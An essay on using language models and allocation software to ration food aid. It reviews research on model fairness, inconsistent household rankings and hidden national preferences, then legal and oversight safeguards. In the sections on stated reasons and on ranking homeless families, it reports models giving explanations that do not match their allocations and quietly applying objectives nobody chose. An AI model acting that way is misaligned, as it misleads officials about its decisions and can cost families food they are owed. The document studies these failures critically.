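Officials who use a poverty formula or a planning tool have at least chosen its objective, even if they overlook what it implies. With a general-purpose language model, an official could paste in a list of families, ask who should eat first and get an answer in seconds without anyone having chosen an objective.

Researchers have tested how language models divide scarce goods only in experiments, none of which shows a model running real food aid. Most of the goods are imaginary. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), even the recipients are smaller language models, which are considered better off when they get more work. Humanitarian research has also tested models on simpler tasks. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested 46 models on categorizing qualitative data, which is very different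 from deciding who gets a ration.

### What "fair" means to a model

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten small division problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. Each model tackled each problem 100 times. The prompt asked for the fairest division and left the model to work out what that meant. In one problem, three people value three items differently and also have 5 units of money to share:

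| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, and Person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45. Among the human respondents, 55.1% proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. In another problem, 32.6% of people chose the perfectly equal split. GPT-4o chose it in 1% of its answers, and the other models never did.

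A possible reason, based on the models' explanations, is that they often give each item to whoever values it most. Here that would give Person 3 two items worth 95 and Person 1 no items, raising the total value, including the money, from 135 to 140. The warehouse plan that delivered the most food similarly sent settlement C nothing, but in this case nobody asked for the largest total.

The same models could behave differently when they only had to choose from a list of possible divisions. GPT-4o then picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude usually picked it too, but Gemini and Llama almost never did. An agency that tested GPT-4o with multiple-choice questions might therefore approve it for favouring equal divisions, then get unequal ones when the model had to write the plans itself. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to minimise inequality,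 it did so in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse.

Those models are now old, but newer ones don't clearly match human judgments any better. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, then said whether their own share was acceptable or whether they would swap it. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching human 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, did so 67% of the time. The general pattern held when the researchers replaced the pirates with refugees and the treasure with disaster supplies. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, which the models essentially never did.

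A model isn't necessarily wrong when it divides goods differently from people. The participants often disagreed with one another, and their views on dividing pirate treasure don't settle how to ration food in a famine. The more basic problem for a food agency is that when it asks for a "fair" plan without specifying a rule, the model supplies one.

### Ranking homeless families

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer parallel to rationing, using confidential homelessness records from St. Louis that covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. A model read two households' questionnaire answers and chose which should get scarce longer-term housing. It did this for a random 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process.

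A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Group | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

When DeepSeek ranked the same young people twice, a person's place in the first ranking was almost no help in predicting their place in the second. The models' rankings also correlated only weakly with the city's main vulnerability score (between −0.20 and 0.22).

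Both models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the records couldn't leave the researchers' computers. Larger models may well do better. The official score is also an unreliable standard for judging the models, since it barely predicted which families and young people got intensive help, so a model could disagree with it and be right. But when a model's own two rankings disagree this much, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

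The researchers could use larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, on ten pairs of households whose details were already public. These models mostly gave consistent answers when asked about the same pair ten times. The prompt mentioned need and limited resources but didn't specify whether housing should go to the people at greatest risk or to those likely to do best. When given only predictions of who would become homeless again, all the models except GPT-3.5 favoured lower-risk households. Homeless services there are supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so an official who relied on one of these models could have reversed that policy without putting the change in writing.

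### An exchange rate for lives

In these experiments the models choose between households. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. From thousands of forced choices, one can work backwards to a score for each outcome, much as economists recover implicit welfare weights from a list of recipients. For *N* lives in country *X*, the researchers fitted the curve

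*U*ₓ(*N*) = *a*ₓ ln *N* + *b*ₓ

where *a*ₓ and *b*ₓ are numbers that make the curve match the model's choices. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their scores are equal. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there scores the same as about ten lives in the second, because e^2.3 is roughly 10.

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives well above American lives. When asked directly whether it prefers any country's people, the same model may answer that it doesn't.

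The curve is an odd way to value lives, because going from one life saved to ten raises the score as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, even within a single country. Few people would want to use it to decide where to send food, even if it fits the model's choices very well.

The main criticism is that the models were forced to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose the middle for every pair. When they removed that option, its answers again ranked the countries. They averaged the answers instead of recalculating the exchange rates, so this isn't a direct check of the ten-to-one figure. Still, it's hard to call a preference deeply ingrained if it disappears when the model can answer "No preference". *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that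 many of 24 models often used a neutral option. When asked for their stated preferences, the models answered that the alternatives were equal or that it depended between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

People do something similar. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes a choice between two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when a coin flip was allowed, most preferred it.

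Supporters of the forced-choice method can answer that a shortage forces choices too. If there is one truck of food and two starving towns, an answer of "no preference" doesn't settle where the truck should go. The agency could toss a coin, and over 1,000 such cases each side would get about 500 trucks. If its software has to name a town, a slight leaning that only breaks ties could send all 1,000 trucks to the same side. The criticism is therefore a good reason both to doubt that GPT-4o places a settled value on an American life and to let an allocation system report a tie.

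*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined whether such rankings affect what models do in other tasks. Seven newer models again made coherent choices about outcomes such as lives saved by nationality or religion, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4% of choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays and do other tasks, telling it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

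That eases the fear that models secretly work towards saving one nationality over another. But the rankings are still a concern for rationing, because an allocator's job is to make the kind of choice in which they appear.

### Changing the names or the question

A person's nationality can affect whom a language model chooses, even when the requests are otherwise the same. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude tended to favour requesters they associated with disadvantage, but two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, chose people from the Global North 85% and 70% of the time, respectively. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of prompts, saying that selecting by nationality would be discriminatory, but it did select by nationality in the vast majority of the others.

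Favouring people from poorer countries is a defensible way to break a tie. But among families in one refugee camp, nationality may be a weak indicator of hunger, and the agency might not know the model was using it.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models for bias using 600 invented requests for financial help, based on patterns in real online fundraising appeals. The models gave minorities an advantage when rating each request separately, but penalised some groups when ranking requests side by side. When requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. The bias was small overall but several times larger in tests that disguised their purpose. An auditor who only changed the surname on a copied application could therefore pass a model that treats real applicants unequally.

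Small changes in presentation affect language models' answers even when the people stay the same. Hosseini and Khanna found that answers shifted with the prompt template and with the order of the goods or recipients, though a family's place in a list should not affect whether it gets food. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of survey answers, or asked for a number instead of words, the models' responses often moved by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

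### Do the reasons explain the choice?

The reason a language model gives for a choice may not match the decision, even though the ability to give reasons makes the model look easier to question than a formula. Hosseini and Khanna found models comparing numbers incorrectly, misusing definitions of fairness and giving explanations that described one aim when the allocation served another.

Han and colleagues examined the reasoning that three models wrote out before answering, and found that the standard of fairness the models used depended mostly on how the question was worded. When the models could see everyone's shares and were asked whether their own was acceptable, they tended to reason about proportional shares or envy, but when asked whether to swap, they reasoned about their own gain. How the goods were divided had much less influence, except when the division left nobody envious.

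In the St. Louis study, researchers looked for the questionnaire answers that best explained each ranking. For families, moving between friends' couches was by far the strongest factor in Llama's first run, but it wasn't among the top five in the second. Unanswered questions also affected where people ranked. A caseworker wouldn't have learned any of this from reading a sensible paragraph about one family.

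Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters with and without giving reasons first, and some ratings shifted considerably. So an agency can't assume that a model would have made the same choice without being asked to explain it.

A model's stated reasons are more useful when someone tests them. If the stated reason for putting a family first is that they have no food, an auditor can change that fact on the form and rerun the case, then restore it and change the surname. If only the surname affects the family's place, the stated reason was wrong. Officials also give false reasons, but an auditor can't test them this way because they remember the case.

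### Sharing a store and voting on a rule

Researchers can also let several models take what they want instead of asking one model to divide the goods. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model draw on a shared resource and can discuss how much to take. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 tonnes each, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and trying to take the same amount the next month would empty the lake.

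Only the largest and most powerful models of the time sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that also helps agents cooperate by telling them the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a given amount. The 54% figure is for models from 2024 and doesn't show how current ones would do. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on the simulation to study agents that govern themselves.

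DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a different approach in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). It trained a system to find a rule that people would vote for. People played an investment game in which they could put money into a common pot that grew, and a rule then divided the proceeds. The training went roughly like this:

1. People played under various rules and voted on which they preferred.
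2. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted.
3. A learning program adjusted the redistribution rule again and again to win more of the simulated votes.
4. New groups of people played under the resulting rule and a rival, then voted between them.

The learned rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and gave less to players who contributed little. It beat several standard rules and others that human players had designed. Unlike the language models asked for a "fair" division, this system had the explicit objective of winning a majority.

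As with the Pittsburgh voting rule, the people of A and B in the warehouse example could outvote settlement C. If everyone had been getting an equal share of the aid, cutting off C would give each person in A and B 25% more, so a program trained to win self-interested votes would be rewarded for finding that rule. Disadvantaged players were better off in DeepMind's game because, in its unequal versions, one of the four players started with more than the other three, so helping the poorer players could also win a majority.

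In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) tries to preserve such differences in a model built for humanitarian aid. He notes that pooling people's choices into a single score can rank an option that harms a minority first. His model keeps eight separate sets of priorities and weights them using information about the person judging. It passed all 16 of his tests, but he ran them on an artificial population whose preferences he had set in advance. This is a sensible first check of the software, but it doesn't show how real people would ration aid. The only human data so far came from 12 people in internal testing, and he didn't train the model on it.

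AllotNet is allowed to put families in a queue for human review but not to reject them. If 1,000 families are in the queue and there is only enough aid for 300, being 900th may be little different from being rejected.

### What a steady answer is worth

Two officials can rank the same families differently, so a model that always gives the same answer has some appeal. Families in identical circumstances would get the same treatment regardless of the day they applied, and an auditor could rerun a decision to find out what went wrong. It is unclear whether models are more consistent than caseworkers in practice. The St. Louis records show who got housing, but not how two caseworkers would have ranked the same households.

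A model can also be steady and still contradict itself. It might put family A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and do so every time. Any ranking of the three must then overrule one of its choices. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with the formula

*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*max

where *T* is the number of such circular triples and *T*max is the most there could be. Thirty households form 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. If 406 are, *ζ* is 0.64.

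The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency-room patients. Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs in all four datasets, but its answers contradicted each other the most in three of them. Llama's answers contradicted each other the least, though its rankings were never the most consistent. An agency that checked only whether the ranking stayed the same would have picked Qwen. Neither measure can detect a consistent bias, since a program that served families in alphabetical order would get a perfect score on both.

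Consistency is most useful when the answers are also close to correct. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, where bias is how far off the estimate is on average. Suppose a family is short of 1,000 kcal a day. Officials' estimates are right on average but typically vary by 300 kcal, while a model always estimates 600 kcal. The model is more consistent, but its error of 400 kcal is larger than the officials' typical error.

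| Who estimates | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One official | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Average of three independent officials | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| The model, asked once or three times | −400 | 0 | 160,000 |

A model that was only 200 kcal too low would have a squared error of 40,000 and beat a single official, but not the average of three. Some of the variation between officials may also be useful, because an official who has visited a family can know things the form leaves out.

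Identical mistakes also keep a wrongly refused family from getting food by applying at another office. Suppose each official wrongly refuses 20% of eligible families, independently of the others. An eligible family that applies at three offices has a 0.8% chance of being refused at all of them. If all three offices use the same model, with the same 20% error rate, and it always gives a family the same answer, that chance rises to 20%. Each office would report the same error rate in both cases.

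## Laws and safeguards for systems that decide who eats

When several offices rely on the same model, a family it wrongly rejects needs someone with the power to overrule it, and preferably a law requiring that person to review the case. Such laws exist, but the most detailed ones protect people in Europe and the United States, while aid agencies and poorer governments do most of the rationing where people are close to starving.

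### The right to food

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that recognises the right to adequate food, binds the more than 170 states that have ratified it. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the treaty issued General Comment 12, which explains what the right involves. Governments must not take away people's access to food, must stop others from doing so, and must provide food to people who can't get it for reasons beyond their control. Denying food to particular groups violates the right, as does blocking humanitarian food aid in a conflict. Victims should have access to a court or another effective remedy.

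A government that can't feed everyone isn't automatically in breach. It has to show that it made every effort to use all the resources it has to keep people free from hunger. The comment gives priority to vulnerable people but contains no rule for choosing between two starving districts. An authority that starved its opponents would clearly violate the treaty, while one that chose max-min over equal shares in the warehouse example probably wouldn't. (The comment is an influential interpretation of the treaty and isn't itself binding. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.)

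In an October 2019 report, Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, applied human-rights law to welfare software. He warned governments against "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". He said they presented new systems as neutral improvements while using them to cut budgets, narrow eligibility and hunt for fraud. The report is only advisory, but Alston also sent a brief to a Dutch court considering SyRI, a system that linked government databases to flag likely welfare fraud, much as Samagra Vedika does. In February 2020 the court struck down the law behind SyRI for violating the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

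### What Europe's AI Act requires, and when

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows how the European Union treats software that decides on benefits. It is a "high-risk" use of AI to judge whether people qualify for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim that assistance, when a public authority does this or someone does it on the authority's behalf. Food benefits would almost certainly count. The main duties are:

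- Before first using the system, the public body must assess whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It sends the results to a regulator.
- It must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.
- The supplier must document what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the main assumptions behind it.
- The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or stop it.

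None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the law's most consequential change. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in service by December 2027 comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly. A welfare office that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

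Data protection law provides some safeguards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A welfare office that nearly always follows a score may therefore fall under the restriction, even if an official signs each letter.

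The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to where the data was collected. The ban would clearly cover a system that withheld food boxes because of someone's voting record. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary proxy means test, since a family's roof and livestock are relevant to its poverty. Phone-based scoring like Togo's is harder to classify. It uses call records that phone companies collect for billing, and a family that scores badly loses aid, but its purpose is to find poor people and the scores do contain some information about poverty.

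### Whom the Act leaves out

The Act covers companies that supply AI in the EU, organisations there that use it, and those elsewhere whose systems produce results for use in the EU. It therefore doesn't cover Telangana's ration cards or Jordan's cash programme. A French charity that scores families in Chad is covered because it is based in the EU, but the high-risk category for benefits includes only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. If the charity is running its own programme, its scoring system probably isn't high-risk.

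The category is also limited to decisions about individual people, so a forecast that steers food to one province rather than another falls outside it. Optimus may not count as AI under the Act, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some traditional optimisation methods from the definition. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as the fingerprint machines in India's ration shops do.

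WFP has its headquarters in Rome, so the Act's wording seems to cover it as an organisation using AI in the EU. The Act's exemption for international organisations applies only to police and judicial cooperation. But under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal process unless it waives that immunity. Haitians who caught cholera in an epidemic that UN peacekeepers had introduced in 2010 sued in New York, but lost in 2016 because of this immunity. A family that WFP's software wrongly dropped would face the same obstacle.

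A good argument for the immunity is that, without it, a government that wanted to starve a region could do so by having its judges give orders to an aid agency. This is a reason to keep national courts out of food distribution in a war, but not to leave families without an independent body to hear their complaints. The UN could create one without giving up its immunity.

### What aid agencies have promised

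WFP's AI strategy for 2025–2027 includes ten ethical principles that the UN system adopted in 2022. Under these principles, life-or-death decisions, as a rule, "must not be ceded to artificial intelligence systems". People should be told when an algorithm has informed a decision about their benefits, and given the reasons in a form they can understand. The principles also call for audits, protection for whistle-blowers and meaningful consultation with the communities affected.

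In the same document, WFP acknowledges that its AI governance and risk framework "has not yet been established" and that the specialised teams meant to validate its models aren't in place. In 2024 it rated its use of AI at level 2, "Experimenting", and it wants to reach level 4, "Transforming", within three years. The road map puts pilot projects in the first year and stronger governance in the second, which seems the wrong way round for any tool that affects who eats. (In 2025 WFP's board approved a framework for accountability and oversight, but this covers the agency in general.)

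The risk was probably small when WFP wrote the strategy, because none of the 21 AI initiatives it lists selects households for food. Many are chatbots, security tools or ways of analysing images and weather. But one, NEMO, uses AI to help collect feedback from hotlines and monitor its quality, so a mistake there could hide families' complaints about other mistakes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes a non-binding *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, which many agencies use as a reference. It recommends collecting no more data than a programme needs, using the data only for compatible purposes, and assessing the risks before starting. It also warns that consent is often a poor legal basis for collecting data, because someone who needs food can't freely refuse. Under the Red Cross's own 2019 biometrics policy, people receiving aid can keep their biometric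 data on a card instead of in a central database, so an army that seized the office's computers wouldn't find their fingerprints there.

### American food benefits

The strongest American protections are older than modern AI. About 40 million people get help buying food through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states run, mostly with federal money. Federal rules require a state to give notice before it cuts a household's benefits and to hold a hearing if the household objects. A 1988 law on computer matching generally bars agencies from cutting benefits over a match between federal databases until they have independently verified it and given the person a chance to reply. A similar rule in Telangana would probably have kept food going to families like Bismillah Bee's, at least until someone had checked whether they owned a car.

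Rules written for AI are weaker. In April 2024 the Department of Agriculture published a framework for states that use AI to run food benefits, but it was mainly guidance, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test AI that affects access to benefits, assess its impact and give people a way to appeal. It does not bind the states, which decide most SNAP cases, or give families a right to sue.

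A budget law of July 2025 may lead states to adopt stricter software. From fiscal year 2028, states with high payment error rates will have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits. The error rate includes overpayments and underpayments to recipients, but not families whom the state wrongly refused. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing everyone whose case looks complicated.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 |
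|---|---|---|
| UN treaty on the right to food | States that ratified it | In force |
| General Comment 12 and Alston's report | Nobody directly | Interpretation and advice |
| EU ban on social scoring | Organisations covered by the AI Act | In force since February 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Suppliers and users covered by the Act | From December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing public systems |
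| UN principles on AI | WFP and other UN bodies, through internal policy | Adopted, but no outside court enforces them |
| Red Cross handbook | Nobody, unless an agency adopts it | Guidance |
| SNAP notice and hearing rules | American states | In force |
| White House memorandum on AI | Federal agencies | Issued April 2025 |

### Publishing the objective and its weights

An agency could publish what its software maximises, including every weight and constraint, and show who would go without food under the resulting plan and under two or three alternatives. This would take little extra work, since the planners already have the numbers. EU rules require less public disclosure. Suppliers must document what a system optimises for and keep the records available to regulators, but the entry in the EU's register needs only a "basic and concise" description of the data and operating logic.

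Rotterdam's experience suggests that outsiders can find problems in a scoring system when they have access to its model and code. The city had scored welfare recipients to decide whom to investigate for fraud, and later gave both to journalists at Lighthouse Reports. In 2023 the journalists showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had already stopped using the system by then, so the findings came too late for the people who had been flagged.

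The best reason to keep some of a household formula secret is that publishing it also shows people how to look poorer, as happened in Colombia. An agency could publish the objective immediately and release the weights on roofs and livestock after registration closes. If the software learned its rule from data, there may be no readable weights, and the agency would have to publish test results instead. These disclosures would not have caught the false match between Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali, because an agency can apply a reasonable rule to the wrong man's records.

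### When there isn't enough food for the floor

A ration floor is a constraint that no plan may breach, so the program can't leave anyone below it to improve the total. But the food has to be sufficient. If place *i* has *n*ᵢ people, each with *y*ᵢ kcal of their own, and a share *d*ᵢ of the food sent there arrives, a supply *S* can bring everyone up to a floor *f* only if

Σ *n*ᵢ × max(0, *f* − *y*ᵢ) / *d*ᵢ ≤ *S*.

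In the warehouse example, a floor at the survival line of 1,500 kcal requires 1,170,000 kcal a day, but only 900,000 are available. An optimiser with this floor as a hard constraint returns no plan and reports that the problem is *infeasible*. Many programs can also list a small set of conflicting constraints, such as the floor for settlement C, the floor for town A and the size of the food supply, but someone still has to choose which one to relax.

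| What the manager changes | What people eat |
|---|---|
| Drops the floor for as few people as possible | 910 people get 1,500 kcal and 90 in C get nothing |
| Lowers the floor equally for everyone | All 1,000 people get 1,275 kcal |
| Sets a floor of 1,000 kcal, then brings as many people as possible to 1,500 | 660 people get 1,500 kcal and 340 get 1,000 |

The last plan first uses 570,000 kcal to bring everyone to 1,000 kcal. The remaining 330,000 kcal raises 660 people in A and B to the survival line, at 500 kcal each. Compared with the first plan, 250 fewer people reach 1,500 kcal, but nobody is left with nothing. If the supply falls below 570,000 kcal, even the 1,000 kcal floor becomes impossible.

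A programmer can avoid the error message by letting the program go below the floor and applying a penalty when it does, but then has to choose whether to penalise the total shortfall or the squared shortfalls. I think it's better for the software to stop and require a named manager to sign for the new floor, provided that someone is on duty to do it. An automatic penalty is quicker but makes the decision easy to miss.

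The greatest danger is that a manager will meet the floor by removing people from the eligibility list. If the 90 people in C no longer count as eligible, the plan that serves the other 910 meets the floor. The floor protects those 90 people only if it covers everyone who met the criteria before the shortage, including those the agency later decides not to serve.

### Measuring who was missed

An agency can estimate exclusion errors by choosing households at random, on and off the list, and visiting them. The sample has to include people who never applied. If the true error rate is about 20% and the agency wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 eligible households:

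1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

If 40% of households are eligible, interviewers must visit about 615 households to find 246 eligible ones. Sampling whole villages costs less per visit but usually requires more households for the same precision. At an assumed $20 a visit, 615 visits cost $12,300, which would fund aid for roughly 90 people for a year under WFP's 2027 plan. That is a real loss, but a small one for a programme serving 100,000 people.

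A government can check its refusals routinely. American states, for example, must review samples of SNAP cases in which they denied, suspended or ended benefits. The published error rate includes faulty notices and other procedural mistakes, so it doesn't show how many eligible families lost food, and the reviews leave out people who never applied. The budget law bases its penalties on the separate error rate for payments, so states have less reason to act on what they find in these reviews.

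It's also hard to defend asking a starving family detailed questions and then leaving without giving it food. The survey team could have the authority to enrol any eligible family it finds, with rations from a reserve. The team may be unable to enter a besieged area, and a low error rate for the villages it can reach would then be misleading.

### Food for appeals and during disputes

A family that wins an appeal may still get no food unless the office has kept rations in reserve. An office can estimate the reserve it needs by multiplying the number of families it refuses by the share who appeal and the share of appeals that succeed. If it refuses 2,000 families, 20% appeal and 25% of those succeed, it needs 100 rations. If those rates are right, 120 rations would nearly always be enough to cover chance variation. South Sudan's contingency reserve is encouraging, but I know of no trial measuring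 how many wrongly excluded families such reserves help. Appeals also favour people with a phone, a literate relative or the strength to walk to the office, so the reserve should also be open to families whom neighbours or survey teams identify.

Families already receiving food have a stronger claim. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. SNAP households that request a hearing in time can usually keep their old benefits until the decision or the end of their approval period. If they lose, they must repay what they weren't entitled to, which may deter honest families who are unsure of their case.

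Whether it makes sense to feed people during a dispute depends on the share *p* of them who turn out to be eligible. If a month without food does harm *H* to an eligible family, and a month's ration for an ineligible family wastes *W*, feeding everyone is better when

*H* / *W* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Telangana approved 7.5% of the requests it decided, so feeding those families during the checks would have been worthwhile if wrongful hunger is more than about 12 times as bad as a wasted ration. In Haryana, where 70% of the removed pensioners were eligible, it would have been worthwhile if wrongful hunger is more than 0.43 times as bad. Faster checks reduce the harm in both cases. Requiring a state to keep feeding people during the checks also gives it a reason to decide quickly, which it doesn't have once it has stopped.

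Justice Hugo Black objected in *Goldberg* that governments would respond by investigating people exhaustively before admitting them to the rolls. This could hurt new applicants, who don't get food while they wait. A severe shortage creates a worse problem, because continuing a disputed ration can deny food to an equally hungry family that certainly qualifies and so has a better claim. Continued rations work best where a programme has food in store and is removing people to prevent fraud, as in India, and less well where WFP is removing eligible people because it has run out of money.

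### Officials who agree with the computer

Human review is the most popular safeguard and may be the most overrated. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting a bad recommendation. The policies can make things worse, because a government can justify a faulty system by pointing to the official who supposedly supervises it.

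From 2014, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Perhaps the algorithm was usually right, but clerks also had little time and worried about having to justify a change. If Indian officials reviewed 10,000 ration card cancellations, 26% of them wrong as in the earlier table, and reversed 0.58%, at most 58 of the 2,600 eligible families would get their cards back.

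Some human review is usually better than none. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. When the state later rechecked the cases, it found that 85% of about 40,000 accusations the system had made by itself were wrong. Where a person had been involved, 44% of about 22,600 were wrong, which is still far too many for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human review might not explain the whole difference.

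An algorithm can also change what officials care about. Green and Yiling Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on imaginary government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made people more cautious about risk in general, and this shift reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Something similar could happen to a food official who sees the chance of fraud but not the chance that a child will go hungry.

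The evidence on whether people defer too readily to algorithms is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested Dutch citizens and civil servants in three experiments and found no sign that they trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. One group of citizens did follow advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants, who were tested soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, didn't. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the scores when they were wrong. The staff could check the scores against other information about the family.

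More generally, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI. This suggests giving reviewers the cases where they have information that the software lacks, such as whether there's a car outside the house.

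An official who has to review 200 flagged families in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to read a screen but not to visit a home. Telangana asked for evidence only from officials who overruled the system. An office could instead require evidence before anyone cancels a card. It could also add cases with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, and it shouldn't call the process human oversight if they catch only 10 of 100.

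The EU's duties fall short of this. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires that reviewers be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on the software, but this awareness doesn't give them the information or time they lack. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works. I find this convincing for cancellations. In a sudden emergency, the requirement could delay a useful tool for months, so an agency might start with a version that can only add families to the list.

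The main argument against human review is that reviewers can be corrupt as well as inattentive. Telangana's officials defended their software on these grounds. An official who can restore a ration card can also demand a bribe for it. Random second checks would help, and so would publishing how often each office overrules the system.

### Who can consent?

A community could approve the criteria and the use of its data before a programme begins. This requires meetings and translators and takes weeks, which may be too long in a famine. Indonesia's village meetings and the Pittsburgh project show that people can take part in such choices, but they don't resolve the Red Cross handbook's objection that hungry people can't freely refuse.

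A majority vote shouldn't override the ration floor either. It would be more useful to let each family refuse biometrics and still get the same ration, perhaps by showing a card or having a neighbour confirm who they are. The share of families who refuse would show how much of the apparent consent was real. Some people would register twice, but that may be worth accepting.

### Audits with real access

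Auditors can help only if the agency and its supplier give them access to the system. After failing to complete its audit of Samagra Vedika, Amnesty International argued that buying such software from private companies makes it harder for outsiders to investigate. Governments could require access in the purchase contract, including a copy of the system that auditors can test with invented families. Amnesty also wants human-rights assessments from design to deployment, and says a government shouldn't use a system whose serious risks it can't sufficiently reduce.

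Auditors with legal powers have done better. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The AI Act generally lets suppliers of benefits systems assess their own compliance instead of requiring a comparable outside check.

An auditor may need to know people's ethnicity to find discrimination. In 2023 Amnesty found that many people in Serbia, particularly Roma and people with disabilities, had lost social assistance when the government introduced a new registry and were struggling to afford food. Without data on who is Roma, nobody could measure how much more often the registry excluded them. The EU's 2026 amendments let more organisations use such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. But in a war, a food register that includes ethnicity could help someone plan a massacre. A separate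 anonymous survey would be safer, even if it gave a less precise answer.

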